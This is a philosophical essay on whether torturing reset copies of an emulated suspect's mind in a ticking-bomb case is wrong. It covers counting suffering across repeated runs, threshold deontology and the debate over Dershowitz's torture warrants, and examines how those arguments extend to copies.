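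By Aaronson's own standard, the police destroy something nobody can replace when they reset a tortured copy, even though his proposal seems to make the reset trivial. The saved file contains nothing from the session, so it is not a complete backup of that copy. The loss grows from small after an hour to large after ten years. His proposal also addresses only destroying minds, not hurting them. It gives no reason to object if the police torture a copy and then preserve it, so it can't show that torture followed by a reset is harmless.

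A more basic objection is that the deleted copy loses its own future. Suppose two copies were started from the same file a minute ago and are running in separate rooms. If the police delete one, society loses almost nothing, because the other knows nearly everything the deleted one knew. But the deleted copy will never see or think anything again, and it gains nothing from having a near-duplicate still running next door. Aaronson counts only what everyone else loses, which is a serious omission if copies are conscious.

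How much the deleted copy loses depends on the future it would have had. If the police were going to keep hurting it, deletion might be a mercy, and the copy might even ask for it. But the police control that future, so they deserve little credit for sparing the copy pain they planned to inflict.

Technicians might try to undo the session more thoroughly by running it backwards, step by step, until the copy was back in its starting state. In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, a talk he described as entertainment, Aaronson asks what this would be like for a brain simulated on a quantum computer. It might have the same thoughts and feelings a second time, or it might have no experiences at all, because the process ends exactly where it began. Aaronson also speculates that only systems that keep making irreversible changes can be conscious. In that case, a perfectly reversible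 session would never have hurt anyone. But the same speculation seems to rule out consciousness in any emulation that technicians can save and restore exactly. If copies are conscious, running the session backwards might only make the copy experience the torture again.

### Autonomy and degradation

Torture is wrong for reasons besides the pain it causes. Many people object that it overrides the victim's will or degrades the victim. Whether these objections still apply after the session is erased depends on whether they are about what the torturer does or about the condition in which he leaves the victim.

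Torture can leave people unable to trust their own judgment or feel in control of their lives. A reset prevents this completely, and the restarted copy is as stubborn as before. But the police overrode the copy's refusal when they forced it to talk, and forgetting does not change that. A surgeon who sedates a patient and performs an operation she has refused violates her autonomy even if she never finds out. The police also keep the address, so the restarted copy still wants to protect a secret that they already know.

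The reset may violate the copy's autonomy a second time. Kolber starts from the common belief that people own their memories and should decide whether to erase them. A patient who wakes during surgery might be grateful for a drug that removes the memory, but the police erase the copy's memory without asking. They may do it for their own convenience, so they can question a fresh copy.

Degradation is harder to judge. If it consists of the victim's shame and loss of self-respect, the copy still feels it during the session, but the reset prevents the years of it that might have followed. But degradation may also consist of treating a person as a thing, whatever the person feels. The reset doesn't undo this and could make it worse, because an officer who hurts a copy, wipes its memory and starts again is treating it like a piece of equipment.

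Shame also works differently from pain. Parfit says the relief people feel when something bad is over does not extend to events that bring pride or shame, which "gild or stain our picture of our lives". Suppose the restarted copy later sees a recording in which it begs for mercy and betrays its friends. It remembers none of this, and the session is over, but it might still be deeply ashamed. It could tell itself that the copy in the recording was somebody else, and if a reset is death, it would be right. That would spare it some shame, but the treatment of the recorded copy would be just as degrading.

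### Nobody left to complain

An ordinary torture victim who survives may be able to tell a lawyer, a doctor or a journalist what happened. A copy that has been reset has no memory of the torture to report. If asked, it might sincerely say that the officers had treated it well, but this would not be evidence that they had. The colonoscopy patient could ask about forgotten pain only because an observer had seen it. A copy's only observers may be the police who hurt it, and they also control the records.

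Savulescu asks whether patients who wake during surgery should receive compensation, even if they can't remember the pain. If a reset amounts to forgetting, the police could owe compensation to the restarted copy. But they would have to tell it what they had done, which would bring back some of the distress the reset was supposed to prevent. If a reset amounts to death, the copy they owe compensation to no longer exists.

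The police could avoid some of these problems by storing the tortured copy at the end of the session. Later, somebody could restart it with a real lawyer present, let it describe what happened and offer it treatment. It could then decide whether it wanted the reset. But the police could no longer say that they had erased the session, because the trauma would still be in the file and the copy would feel it on waking. Keeping only a recording would avoid that and still show what the officers did, but the copy could never add to it or dispute their account of why they did it.

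## Counting the suffering of many copies and repeated runs

If a reset does not cancel the pain of the run it erases, the police have to count that pain in every run. To weigh the harm against the lives saved under premise 5, they need some idea of how large it is. A rough total for the harm is

harm = copies × runs per copy × subjective hours per run × intensity + aftermath

Subjective hours measure time as the copy experiences it, which may differ from clock time. Intensity compares the pain with a standard level, so an hour at intensity 0.5 counts as half an hour at intensity 1. Aftermath is any later suffering the torture causes, such as nightmares, converted into the same units. The total is only a guide to scale, because nobody can measure intensity precisely and some people would deny that two hours of moderate pain ever equal one hour of agony.

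Suppose the police start 50 copies and run each one 20 times, hurting it at intensity 1 for six subjective hours per run. They reset each copy completely after every run, so the aftermath is zero. The suffering totals 6,000 subjective hours, or 250 continuous days, compared with six hours for one session with the original. At a hundred times normal speed, each copy would finish its 20 runs in 72 minutes.

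Because of the resets, no single copy experiences 250 days of torture. A prisoner who did would probably suffer more per hour towards the end, as injuries and despair built up. The 1,000 separate sessions may therefore be less bad than 250 days in one mind, but they still contain a thousand times as much torture as one session.

Including the aftermath narrows the gap a lot. If the original survives and spends 1,560 hours over the next thirty years reliving his six hours of torture, and reliving it is as bad as the torture was, his total is 1,566 hours. The police would have to put copies through 261 erased runs to cause as much suffering. If reliving it is half as bad, the number falls to 131. So there is a reasonable case that torturing copies is kinder than torturing the man himself if the police need a few dozen runs, but not if they need a thousand.

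### Hours of torture for each life saved

Suppose the 1,000 runs raise the chance of stopping the bomb by 20 percentage points. With 100 people in danger, that saves 20 lives on average, or one life for every 300 hours of torture. This is worth it only if one death is worse than 300 hours of torture. The result also depends heavily on these assumed numbers.

| What changes | Hours of torture | Lives saved on average | Hours per life |
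|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the test case) | 6,000 | 20 | 300 |
| 10 copies with 5 runs each, and the same gain | 300 | 20 | 15 |
| Painless methods come first, so torture adds only 5 points | 6,000 | 5 | 1,200 |
| Each run lasts 30 subjective days | 720,000 | 20 | 36,000 |
| A million people are in danger | 6,000 | 200,000 | 0.03 |

The police control most of what determines the amount of suffering, and they can easily add more runs. But each extra run saves fewer lives on average than the one before. Suppose that in one case out of five, torture could stop a bomb that would otherwise explode, and that in those cases each run has an independent 2 per cent chance of producing the address. If the police complete all 1,000 runs, the first 100 save about 17 lives on average, at 35 hours of torture per life. The other 900 save fewer than three, at about 85 days per life. The average over all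 the runs is 300 hours per life, and police who looked only at that figure would not see that most of the torture saved very few people.

Some philosophers object to adding up harms to different people. Their reason, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes it, is that nobody suffers the combined harm. No copy feels 6,000 hours of pain, so perhaps the figure means nothing. But by the same reasoning five deaths are no worse than one, and few of the philosophers who discuss the idea accept that. The police can't accept it either. Their case depends on 100 deaths being much worse than one, so they have to add up the copies' pain as well as the deaths.

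### Whether identical brains have one experience or two

The formula assumes that a second run adds a second amount of pain. This is less obvious if the two runs are exactly alike. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in the same conscious state have two experiences (Duplication) or share one (Unification), and he argues for Duplication.

His ethical argument starts with someone considering whether to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so pain is no reason to avoid making it. It would also be less wrong to torture somebody if an exact duplicate of the victim's brain state already existed somewhere, which is hard to believe. The universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible human brain state almost certainly occurs somewhere, whatever anyone does. Unification would then imply that nobody can cause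 or prevent pain.

Bostrom's other argument concerns evidence, such as astronomers' finding that the faint radiation left over from the early universe has a temperature of 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers will get a reading of 3.1 degrees by mistake. A reading of 2.7 is still good evidence, because if the true temperature is 2.7, far more observers will see that figure than 3.1. But if identical experiences merge into one, each possible experience of reading 2.7 or 3.1 happens once, however many observers have it, so neither reading would be much evidence of the temperature.

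A defender of Unification could try to block both conclusions in some other way, and someone who thinks the universe is finite may be less worried by them. The simplest objection to Unification does not depend on cosmology: it is very odd to suppose that whether a man in a cell feels pain tonight depends on what is happening in a brain in another galaxy.

The philosopher Arnold Zuboff (1990) disagrees. In *One Self*, he imagines a scientist who gives identical stimulation to two identical brains at opposite ends of a table. The scientist swaps a quarter of one brain for the matching quarter of the other. This seems to move neither subject to the other end of the table, and the same goes for swapping the second, third and fourth quarters. Yet by the end, all the material has changed places, as if the scientist had simply exchanged the whole brains, which surely would have moved the subjects.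 Zuboff concludes that there was only ever one subject, having one experience in both places. He compares an experience to a novel, because two copies of *Huckleberry Finn* in a shop are still one novel with one Huck.

Bostrom replies that two streams of experience exist throughout the swap, one for each brain. People can disagree about which brain ended up where, but there are still two streams. This seems right for counting pain, because the police need to know the amount of pain rather than its location.

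Zuboff goes much further and claims that every conscious being is the same subject. Closer to Truth's *Zuboff’s Universalism* describes the argument from probability that he now considers decisive. On the ordinary view, a person exists only because one particular sperm out of about 200 million fertilized the egg, and the same is true of every ancestor. If any conscious being would have been you, your existence needed no such luck. The usual reply is that only people who exist can wonder about their luck. Zuboff answers that this doesn't explain why the lucky person was you rather than somebody else.

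If Zuboff is right, the bomber, the copies and the people near the bomb are all one subject. He infers that retributive punishment makes no sense, because it would also fall on the victim. But the pain would still matter in his view, because this one subject should care equally about all sentient beings.

### Why useful runs count separately

The police can mostly ignore this dispute because they learn nothing from an exact repeat. If two runs start from the same saved state and receive exactly the same inputs on reliable computers, the second will match the first word for word. If the copies were questioned differently, their agreement might at least be weak evidence. To learn something new, the police have to change a question, a threat or at least some random input, and then the two copies no longer have the same experience.

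On Bostrom's view, two different sessions contain two experiences. Zuboff's view also requires the police to count both. He imagines someone who temporarily disconnects the two halves of their brain, so that one half hears a wonderful concert while the other studies something dreary. He thinks one person both enjoys the concert and suffers through the studying, although neither half knows about the other. On his view, a single subject would likewise feel the pain of both interrogations.

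The dispute does matter for the parts that runs share. Suppose all 1,000 runs are identical for five hours and differ only in the sixth. According to Duplication, the total is still 6,000 hours. According to Unification, the shared five hours count once, so the total is 5 + 1,000 = 1,005 hours. But even if Duplication is right, the police could reduce the total to 1,005 hours by saving the copy after five hours and starting every run from there. Repeating the five hours 999 more times would add nothing useful and might add a great deal of pain.

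Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, raises a harder problem about runs that are almost the same. He imagines emulating the life of Alice, a dying 21-year-old, many times in a simulated world that has no effect on anything outside it. He considers the views that repeating her life adds no value (replication futility) and that a repeat adds less value than a new person's life would (replication inferiority). Kent finds it hard to reject the intuition that a billion identical Alices are worth less than a billion different people. He then supposes that each repeat has a tiny glitch, such as a slightly different shade of colour at one point in her visual field. A change that small can hardly make much difference to the value, so if exact repeats add little, near repeats must add little too.

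Kent's reasons for giving less weight to near-identical lives concern good lives. He finds a universe of identical Alices less interesting, and he thinks it unfair to give one person many lives when others could have one each. If these reasons applied to pain, the police could argue that 1,000 sessions with slightly different questions are not much worse than one. But an hour of agony doesn't become less bad because somebody else has already had a very similar one, and it is hardly fair to concentrate a thousand sessions on copies of one man. The argument about glitches also works in reverse. Someone who is sure that two slightly different sessions both count should conclude that two identical ones do as well.

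Kent sees no good reason to care whether repeated lives happen at the same time or one after another. If timing doesn't matter for pain either, torturing 50 copies 20 times each is as bad as torturing 1,000 copies once each, unless resetting a copy between runs makes a difference.

### Replaying a session from storage

The police might also want to look back at a session they have already held. *An ethical puzzle about brain emulation*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, asks whether this could hurt anyone. The post describes five scenarios:

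1. Someone kidnaps John Smith, scans his brain, tortures him and then restores his mind and body as if nothing had happened.
2. They use the scan to simulate ten seconds of torture, over and over.
3. They store every step of the simulation on a disk, then load the steps into a computer's memory one after another.
4. They do the same with an encrypted recording, having lost the key.
5. They do the same again, but with a one-time pad, which is a random key as long as the recording itself.

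The writer is sure that torturing Smith and restoring him is wrong, and that loading the data scrambled by a one-time pad is harmless, because that amounts to writing random bytes to memory. It is hard to say where the wrong stops, since each scenario seems to be a minor technical variation on the one before.

The most plausible place to draw the line is between simulating the torture and replaying it. In the simulation, the computer works out each brain state from the one before, so the pain at one moment helps to cause the scream at the next. In the replay, it only fetches stored states. If a technician changed one of them, the next would appear exactly as before. Bostrom's test for how many minds a computer is running depends on what its parts would do if their inputs were different. Extending this test to a recording suggests that the replay contains no new mind, because nothing in it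 would respond to a different input. The original simulation still caused suffering, which the police should count once.

If the sequence of states is enough for suffering, as some people think, then the replay hurts Smith again. But it is then hard to say which versions of the recording would not hurt him. Encrypting the recording changes only its format, and since one short key would unlock it, the encrypted version still seems to contain the torture. With a one-time pad, however, one possible key turns the same bytes into a brain in agony and another turns them into a happy one. It would be very strange if loading those bytes caused both the agony and the happiness.

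The line between calculating and replaying may not be sharp. The writer of the post imagines a computer that randomly chooses at each step whether to calculate the next state or fetch a stored one. Nobody could tell from the results which it had done. In *A Simulacrum of Revenge*, Aguirre describes a djinn that wants a simulated human to suffer and discovers that it can skip most of the simulation's steps. It worries that calculating a tenth of them might produce only a tenth of the suffering. Bostrom argues that unreliable hardware can, in some cases, produce a fractional number of identical experiences, so a fraction is not an absurd answer. Police who are unsure could count a partly calculated session as a whole one.

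Encrypting a live session would plausibly not prevent the copy's suffering, even if nobody outside could see it. Some methods let a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, and the computer would still work out each state of the copy's brain from the one before.

A full recording would also be enormous. The post estimates that storing each second of a brain's activity would take 120 petabytes, at one byte per connection per millisecond. A six-hour run would need about 2.6 million petabytes. It would take far less storage to keep the starting state and the inputs, and recompute the session whenever someone wanted to examine it. But if Bostrom is right, every such review would torture somebody for another six hours. A video of what the copy and the interrogator said would be safer and usually enough.

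### Thresholds and the number of victims

Some people who would allow torture in an emergency accept a threshold like those McMahan describes, rather than just comparing totals. This view is called threshold deontology. Deontologists hold that some acts, such as torturing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would have the best results, but threshold deontologists make an exception when enough is at stake. *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander, 2000) discusses the legal philosopher Michael Moore's version, in which it is wrong to torture an innocent person to save two or three others but may be right if the number is large enough. If the copies are innocent, the police need to know whether stakes high enough to justify torturing one copy would also justify torturing fifty.

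According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some thresholds for justifying a wrong are fixed, while others rise with the seriousness of the wrong, so that it takes less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. Torturing fifty people is surely a more serious wrong than torturing one. If the threshold ignored that difference, then once enough lives were at stake to justify torturing one victim, the police could torture more without further justification.

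Alexander imagines that the threshold for torturing one innocent person is 100 lives, and that a terrorist is holding 100 hostages. The police have the terrorist's innocent brother and sister and torture both, unsure whether hurting one will be enough. The threshold allowed them to torture one but not two, so they seem to have wronged only one of the siblings, and there is no way to say which. With fifty copies of the same man, there would be even less reason to pick out one as the permissible victim.

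If the threshold rose in strict proportion to the number of victims, torturing 50 copies would require 5,000 lives at stake. If each reset is a death, so that every run has a new victim, 1,000 runs would require 100,000 lives. Wonnell (2011), in *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency*, doubts that the threshold should be strictly proportional. Someone might agree to kill ten innocent people only if this saved at least ten thousand, a ratio of one to a thousand. The same ratio would forbid killing ten million people to save the other seven billion on Earth, which seems wrong. This is a reason to relax the ratio when the survival of humanity is at stake, but the test case involves 100 people.

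The police would torture 50 copies to save 20 lives on average, so they would have more victims than people they expected to save. It is hard to imagine a threshold for torturing the innocent that allows this. Judging each run separately doesn't help, because each run has one victim and saves an average of only 0.02 lives. If the police justified the first run by pointing to all 100 people, then called the other 999 runs a continuation of it, they would be using the same excuse inquisitors used for a second session of torture.

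Critics also complain that any exact threshold is arbitrary, since nobody can explain why it should be 1,000 lives and not 900. Cook, in a thesis defending thresholds, suggests treating them as ranges. For example, if killing an innocent person would save between 50 and 100 lives, either killing or refusing might be permissible, and above 100 refusing would be wrong. Cook would find the limits by averaging people's considered moral judgments within each culture. That might work for familiar cases, but most people have never judged how bad it is to torture the same man fifty times at once, and their answers could easily depend on whether the survey called the victims people or software.

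Copies could also make a threshold easier to reach dishonestly. In another of Alexander's cases, the threshold is 100 lives, but the terrorist has only 99 hostages. The police trick a man in a wheelchair into moving close to the bomb, which brings the number to 100 and allows them to torture the terrorist's innocent mother. Cook argues that luring the man there is wrong. If emulated people count as lives at stake, the police could reach 100 without him by starting one more emulation on a computer in the building.

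## Torture warrants and the step from one case to a practice

Police who start an extra emulation so that they qualify to torture somebody are exploiting the rules rather than responding to an emergency. According to premise 6, allowing torture in one case will not spread it to others, so this should not be a serious worry. Many lawyers who write about the ticking bomb think this premise is the weakest of the six.

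The debate often confuses three claims. John Blackler described officers who, on a very hot afternoon, beat a car thief until he told them where he had left a child. Someone might think that the officers did the right thing, that a court should excuse them or punish them lightly, or that the law should have let them get permission beforehand. None of these claims follows from the others. Because the officers were under pressure, a jury can excuse them even if they acted wrongly. The beating can also be right in this case even if a law permitting such acts would do a great deal of damage. The ticking-bomb story mostly supports the claim that the act was right, but a law has to cover many other cases, most of which will be less clear.

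### Dershowitz's proposal

Dershowitz (2004), in *Tortured Reasoning*, traces the idea of a torture warrant to a visit to Israel in the late 1980s. Israel's security service was putting smelly sacks over suspects' heads, blasting them with noise and shaking them violently. When Dershowitz condemned this in lectures, people of all political views asked him about the ticking bomb. He realised that people were using an extremely rare case to defend an everyday practice. He asked his audiences why, if the ticking bomb was their reason, they did not limit the rough treatment to that case and require interrogators to get a judge's approval first. Israel's government and judges rejected the idea. He proposed it again in the United States after the attacks of September 2001, in his 2002 book *Why Terrorism Works*.

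Dershowitz's main reason for proposing torture warrants is that torture will happen anyway. Countries that have signed treaties against it still practise it, and he believes that any country facing an imminent nuclear or biological attack would use it. If so, the realistic choice is between hidden torture by junior officials and visible torture that a senior official must answer for. An interrogator would present the evidence to a judge, who would either sign the warrant or take responsibility for refusing. Dershowitz expects this to reduce torture to the smallest possible amount. He also thinks warrants are fairer to interrogators than a necessity defence, which Israel's Supreme Court left open in 1999, because nobody should have to risk prison by guessing what a court will later decide.

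Dershowitz deliberately does not say whether he would approve of torturing a terrorist to prevent a mass killing, and he says he opposes torture "as a normative matter". He therefore defends giving permission in advance without claiming that the act would be right. He complains, with some justification, that many critics have missed this.

But the fact that officials will do something anyway is not usually enough reason to license it. William Schulz, then the head of Amnesty International USA, opposed warrants for torture just as he opposed warrants for police brutality, police perjury and prisoner rape, which also happen. Dershowitz asked in reply whether Schulz preferred to close his eyes to these evils. That reply works only if warrants would reduce torture, or at least make someone accountable for it, so Dershowitz's case rests on a prediction about how officials and judges would behave.

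### Breaking the law and facing judgment

Richard Posner reviewed Dershowitz's book in 2002. He agreed that torture could be necessary in an extreme case, and has called it irresponsible to insist otherwise, but he did not want rules permitting it. He thought that if the law defined when officials may torture, some would test the limits, and torture, once regulated, would soon become common. He preferred to keep the ban and accept that nobody would enforce it in an extreme emergency.

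The legal scholar Oren Gross wants more openness than this. He would keep the ban absolute, but an official who thinks a catastrophe leaves no alternative would break it, admit this publicly and wait for judgment. Prosecutors might decline to charge the official, a jury might acquit, or a president might grant a pardon, but the official might also go to prison. Gross thinks this uncertainty is useful because it discourages anyone not convinced that the emergency is real. Posner's version gives less protection against abuse, because an official who knows that the ban will not apply in an emergency has good reason to decide that the situation is an emergency.

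Seumas Miller, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on torture, thinks torture can be morally right in a one-off emergency but should still be illegal. Laws have to work in police forces, armies and prisons as they are, and these institutions slip easily into routine brutality. An officer who was right to torture should therefore still stand trial, though the court can consider the circumstances when sentencing. Convicting a person for doing the right thing may be necessary to maintain a rule that stops many other officers who would be wrong to torture, though some people find such a conviction odd.

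Scarry (2004), in *Five Errors in the Reasoning of Alan Dershowitz*, argues that the risk of prison also helps an interrogator think clearly. Dershowitz had asked his audiences to raise their hands if they would torture to stop a nuclear bomb, and almost everyone did. Scarry would also ask who would give up their own liberty or life to save the city. She expects just as many hands, since far more people have died to save others than have tortured to do so. If so, someone who is sure about the bomb does not need immunity, and someone who is willing to torture but not sure enough to risk jail learns that the evidence is too weak. A warrant removes this test, though Scarry drily suggests that the test could be kept if the judge who signed the warrant also agreed to go to jail.

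Her test would not work for everyone, since a reckless officer might pass it easily and a timid one might let a city burn. Still, it is easy to apply and takes no time, and the person who must take it is the one who knows the evidence best.

### The certainty in the story

In the ticking-bomb story, we know that the bomb exists and that the man in the cell planted it. Real officials have to find these things out. Scarry reports that in the two and a half years after September 2001, the United States detained 5,000 foreign nationals as suspected terrorists without access to a lawyer. It charged three of them with terrorism-related acts, and courts acquitted two. She asks why, if we may imagine knowing for certain who has the secret, we don't also imagine knowing where the bomb is.

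Luban (2005), in *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb*, examines the most commonly cited real case. In 1995 the Philippine police tortured a bomb-maker and learned of an al-Qaeda plot to blow up eleven American airliners. They had beaten and burned him for weeks, and were surprised that he survived. During those weeks they did not know of the plot, or whether he had anything to tell them, so saving those lives cannot have been their reason for torturing him.

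Luban thinks the argument has no obvious stopping point once the certainty is gone. A 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people saves ten lives on average, so perhaps the police may torture nine people for it. If one of fifty prisoners knows something, perhaps they may torture all fifty. And someone who has accepted torturing 49 innocent people can hardly object to torturing a suspect's family. A defender could draw a line, for instance by requiring a 90 per cent probability that the prisoner knows. But the defender has to show that officials will respect the line when they are frightened, and nothing in the original story shows that they would.

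Scheppele (2005), in *Hypothetical Torture in the “War on Terrorism”*, describes how the ticking-bomb story works in public debate. People who admit that they would torture once, to save millions, can no longer say that they would never do it, and the conversation turns to how many lives are enough. One of the generals behind Argentina's "dirty war" of the 1970s and 1980s defended torture by describing a bomb in an apartment building that would kill 200 people within twenty minutes. His example shows that the story has been used to defend a practice that looked nothing like it, although this use does not refute the argument itself.

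### Torture as somebody's job

The story also describes one desperate decision, but Luban points out that people in real organisations follow policies and guidelines and divide the work. A state that wants torture to be available when a bomb is ticking needs people who know how to do it. It also needs trainers to teach them to overcome their revulsion, researchers to study techniques, and doctors to keep the prisoners alive. These people will still be there between emergencies. The official who worries about whether a case is a real emergency is rarely the interrogator, who just learns that the rules have changed.

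The British philosopher Bob Brecher develops this point in *Torture and the Ticking Bomb* (2007). He argues that an amateur who starts hurting a prisoner with an hour left is unlikely to get a true answer, so the case requires a professional torturer and an institution to support one. Brecher thinks that asking what you would do in the room is a poor way to decide what a society should permit. He is willing to argue from consequences, and concludes that making torture a normal profession would do a society more harm than the torture could prevent.

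There is some evidence that torture spreads. Luban writes that Israeli interrogators were torturing two-thirds of their Palestinian captives before the Supreme Court intervened in 1999. In Argentina, torture began partly because guerrilla cells fled 48 hours after a member disappeared, so interrogators had two days to get information. Many torturers had qualms at first, but by the end young officers were betting on who could kidnap the prettiest girl to rape and torture. Luban also relies on the Stanford Prison Experiment, in which students playing guards quickly became abusive. This is weaker evidence than it seemed in 2005, because later archival work showed that the experimenters had encouraged the guards to be tough.

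Dershowitz could answthat none of these torturers needed a warrant. He himself cites Israel as a place where the ticking bomb excused a much wider practice, and he wants judges involved for that reason. His proposal therefore depends on judges being willing to refuse. Scarry notes that the American court that approves surveillance of suspected foreign agents had received an estimated 25,000 warrant requests in 25 years and refused one. This may partly mean that officials brought only strong cases. But a judge who hears only one side, and is told that a city may be destroyed by evening, would find it even harder to refuse than a judge considering a wiretap. Luban adds that politicians choose judges, so a government that accepts torture will tend to appoint judges who accept it too.

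Warrants might not improve accountability either. Scarry divides future torturers into those who get a warrant and those who don't. Torturers with a warrant would leave a record, but they would already have permission, so it is unclear what they would have to answer for. Search warrants have often protected officials from later claims of trespass. Torturers without a warrant would leave no more of a record than they do now. She thinks Dershowitz also overlooks how much newspapers, human rights groups and official inquiries already document under a complete ban.

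Waldron's objection in *Torture and Positive Law* (2004) would hold even if judges signed only one warrant in fifty years. He calls the ban on torture a legal archetype, a rule that also stands for the spirit of a much larger body of law. The ban stands for the commitment to break the link between law and brutality. Officials handcuff people and lock them up, but they are not supposed to rule by terror or by breaking people's will. Courts also interpret other rules by reference to the ban. In 1952, for example, the US Supreme Court threw out a drug conviction because the police had had the suspect's stomach pumped to recover two capsules, a method it thought too close to the rack and the screw. That comparison would carry much less weight if another judge had authorised the rack. *Heaven*, an essay in the UCLA Law Review, summarises Waldron as concluding that torture corrupts law in its essence.

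Whether one torture warrant would weaken other legal protections is a factual question, and nobody has good evidence on it. The law already allows police to shoot dangerous people and, in some places, allows executions, so a sceptic could ask why one torture warrant would do damage that these have not. The best answer is probably that a torture warrant makes the courts help force a person to turn against himself, which an execution, however terrible, does not.

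### Why nobody can improvise the torture of a copy

None of these writers discusses emulations, but their arguments extend to copies fairly directly. Blackler's officers needed only their fists, but to torture a copy, the police need a scanner, software that can run the result, and a scan taken after the suspect learned the secret. Somebody has to set all of this up in advance, so Brecher's point that torture needs an institution applies even to the first copy.

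Most of that institution might exist for other reasons, though. Hospitals might scan patients, and police might routinely interview copies without hurting them. An emulation accurate enough to remember an address would presumably also feel a simulated burn, so the police could go from interviewing copies to torturing them with one decision, without new equipment or staff.

Luban's trained torturers might also disappear. A copy running at high speed needs a program or another emulation to question it, so the state could manage with very few hardened interrogators. Fewer people would then learn to hurt others for a living, which is a real gain. But if the questioner is a conscious emulation, the state has still trained a torturer, and one that can be kept working indefinitely. A program can be sent to every police station in the country, and the officer who starts it may see only a progress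 bar. This removes one of the few checks on torture that have worked, which is that witnesses sometimes report it. The abuses at the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq came to light because guards took photographs and a fellow soldier reported them. An officer who has not seen or heard any abuse is much less likely to report it.

### What a warrant could control

The limits of the torture warrants Dershowitz proposes would be easier to enforce on copies than on people. A computer can record every question, answer and subjective hour of a run. It can also stop the run at a set limit, which no interrogator can be relied on to do. These controls would address Scarry's complaint that a warrant holder may stray from what the judge allowed.

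The police could still alter the log, but a simple method makes that difficult. Each new entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it, so changing an old entry changes every code after it. The police send the latest code to the court every minute, so if they later rewrote the previous hour, the court would notice a mismatch.

Auditors could check the transcripts afterwards. Suppose the police broke the rules in ten of 1,000 logged runs. If auditors read a random 5 per cent of the transcripts, they have about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten. If they read 20 per cent, the chance is about 89 per cent.

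Judges would also have more time to consider a warrant. Suppose a judge takes three hours to read the evidence. Police who hold back while they wait lose three hours with a human prisoner, but if they have a copy running at a hundred times normal speed, they can carry out 300 subjective hours of painless interviews in the meantime and show the judge the results. The interviews may well make the warrant unnecessary.

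### Weaker suspicion

But the same technology makes torture less risky for the police. When they torture a man, they might kill him, they have to hide or explain his injuries, and he may sue. These problems give them a selfish reason to save torture for cases where they are fairly sure. If they torture a copy instead, the original suspect is uninjured and may never know that anything happened.

If copying made torture easier, even a careful judge could end up granting mostly mistaken warrants. Suppose a judge grants warrants for 90 per cent of suspects who know where a bomb is and 10 per cent of those who don't. While torture is difficult, the police apply only for their 20 best suspects, of whom ten know. The judge grants nine warrants for people who know and one for someone who doesn't, so 90 per cent of the warrants are correct. Once copying makes torture easy, the police apply for 1,000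 suspects, of whom the same ten know. The judge now grants nine correct warrants and 99 mistaken ones, so only about 8 per cent are correct, even though the judge's error rates have not changed.

A court could limit the number of applications, or insist on stronger evidence as the numbers rose. But it would be under pressure to do the opposite. If the police already had scans of all 1,000 suspects, refusing to look at 980 of them while a bomb was ticking would seem negligent, especially to people who think of copies as software.

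### Scans that outlast the emergency

A stored scan stays as it was, whereas a human prisoner eventually goes home or dies, and his information goes out of date. The police could restart the scan ten years later to ask who rented the suspect a flat or who once lent him money, even though lives might no longer depend on the answer.

Luban writes that most interrogation of terrorism suspects is a general search for anything that might help unravel their organisation. A stored scan would suit that kind of search much better than a ticking-bomb case. An old scan is nearly worthless for finding a bomb planted last night, but it could be very useful for investigating the suspect's friends. The reason for making the scan would expire within hours, but investigators would be tempted to use it for decades. The temptation might also spread to ordinary crime, since a detective with an unsolved murder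 and a scan of the likely killer would have to resist using it.

### Runs that nobody sees

Secret torture has usually required a building, guards, transport and somebody to feed the prisoners. The CIA's secret prisons became known partly because so many people were involved. Torturing a copy in secret would require a computer and a copy of the mind file, and there would be no witness once the copy was reset.

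This weakens the alternatives to warrants as well. Scarry's test depends on the torturer expecting to answer for what he did. If torture carries ten years in prison, reducing an officer's chance of being caught and convicted from 50 per cent to 1 per cent reduces the average penalty from five years to about five weeks. Gross relies on officials to come forward, and a conscientious one still could, with the complete log as evidence. But an official who had tortured the copy of a man who knew nothing would have a strong reason to keep quiet. The public would then hear mostly about the successes and might conclude that torture works much better than it does.

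Copying a suspect's mind makes hidden torture more likely, which strengthens Dershowitz's claim that torture will happen whatever the law says. It also makes the court easier to bypass, so his remedy of requiring a warrant is less likely to work.

How serious this is depends on how much hardware an emulation needs. Inspectors can find a building full of specialised machines and measure what the machines do, but they can't do the same for an emulation that runs on a laptop.

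### Drafting a warrant for a copy

If a law on warrants to torture copies followed Dershowitz's aim of limiting torture to the ticking-bomb case, it would need at least the following conditions.

| Condition | Could a court enforce it? |
|---|---|
| The police expect a specific attack within hours, and the warrant expires after that | Yes, on a system that refuses to start runs after the deadline |
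| Strong evidence shows that the original knew the location before the scan | Partly. The judge can check dates, but has little time and hears mainly from the police |
| The police have already tried painless methods | Mostly. Transcripts show what they tried, though not always how hard |
| Total subjective hours and intensity stay below a limit, across all copies | Yes for hours on the official system, but only roughly for intensity |
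| An advocate for the copy watches each run and can stop it | Yes at normal speed. At high speed the advocate would have to be a program or an emulation |
| The police ask only about this attack | Partly. An advocate can block a question, but nobody can make the police forget an answer |
| Officers who mislead the judge lose their protection | Yes in principle, though Scarry's point about search warrants suggests that courts may seldom look again |
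| The police destroy the scan and all duplicates afterwards | No. They can show that they deleted one file, but not that no other exists |

The warrant's limit on hours has to cover all copies together. Otherwise the police could run a thousand copies for six hours each without exceeding a six-hour limit per copy.

The last condition conflicts with accountability. Somebody has to keep the tortured copy to find out what the police did and to let the copy describe it or receive treatment. But the only way to make sure that nobody questions the copy again is to destroy it. A court could give it to an independent custodian, but then the copy's safety would depend on every future custodian and government.

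Nearly all the conditions a court could enforce apply only to runs on the official system. A judge could use the log to check that nobody had changed the record of those runs, but not to rule out runs elsewhere. To make the police use the official system, the custodian would have to scan the suspect, keep the only copy and run it on its own machines, so that the police never held the file. If the police did the scanning, they could make a duplicate before they spoke to a judge, and they would then have little reason to apply for a warrant except to protect themselves.

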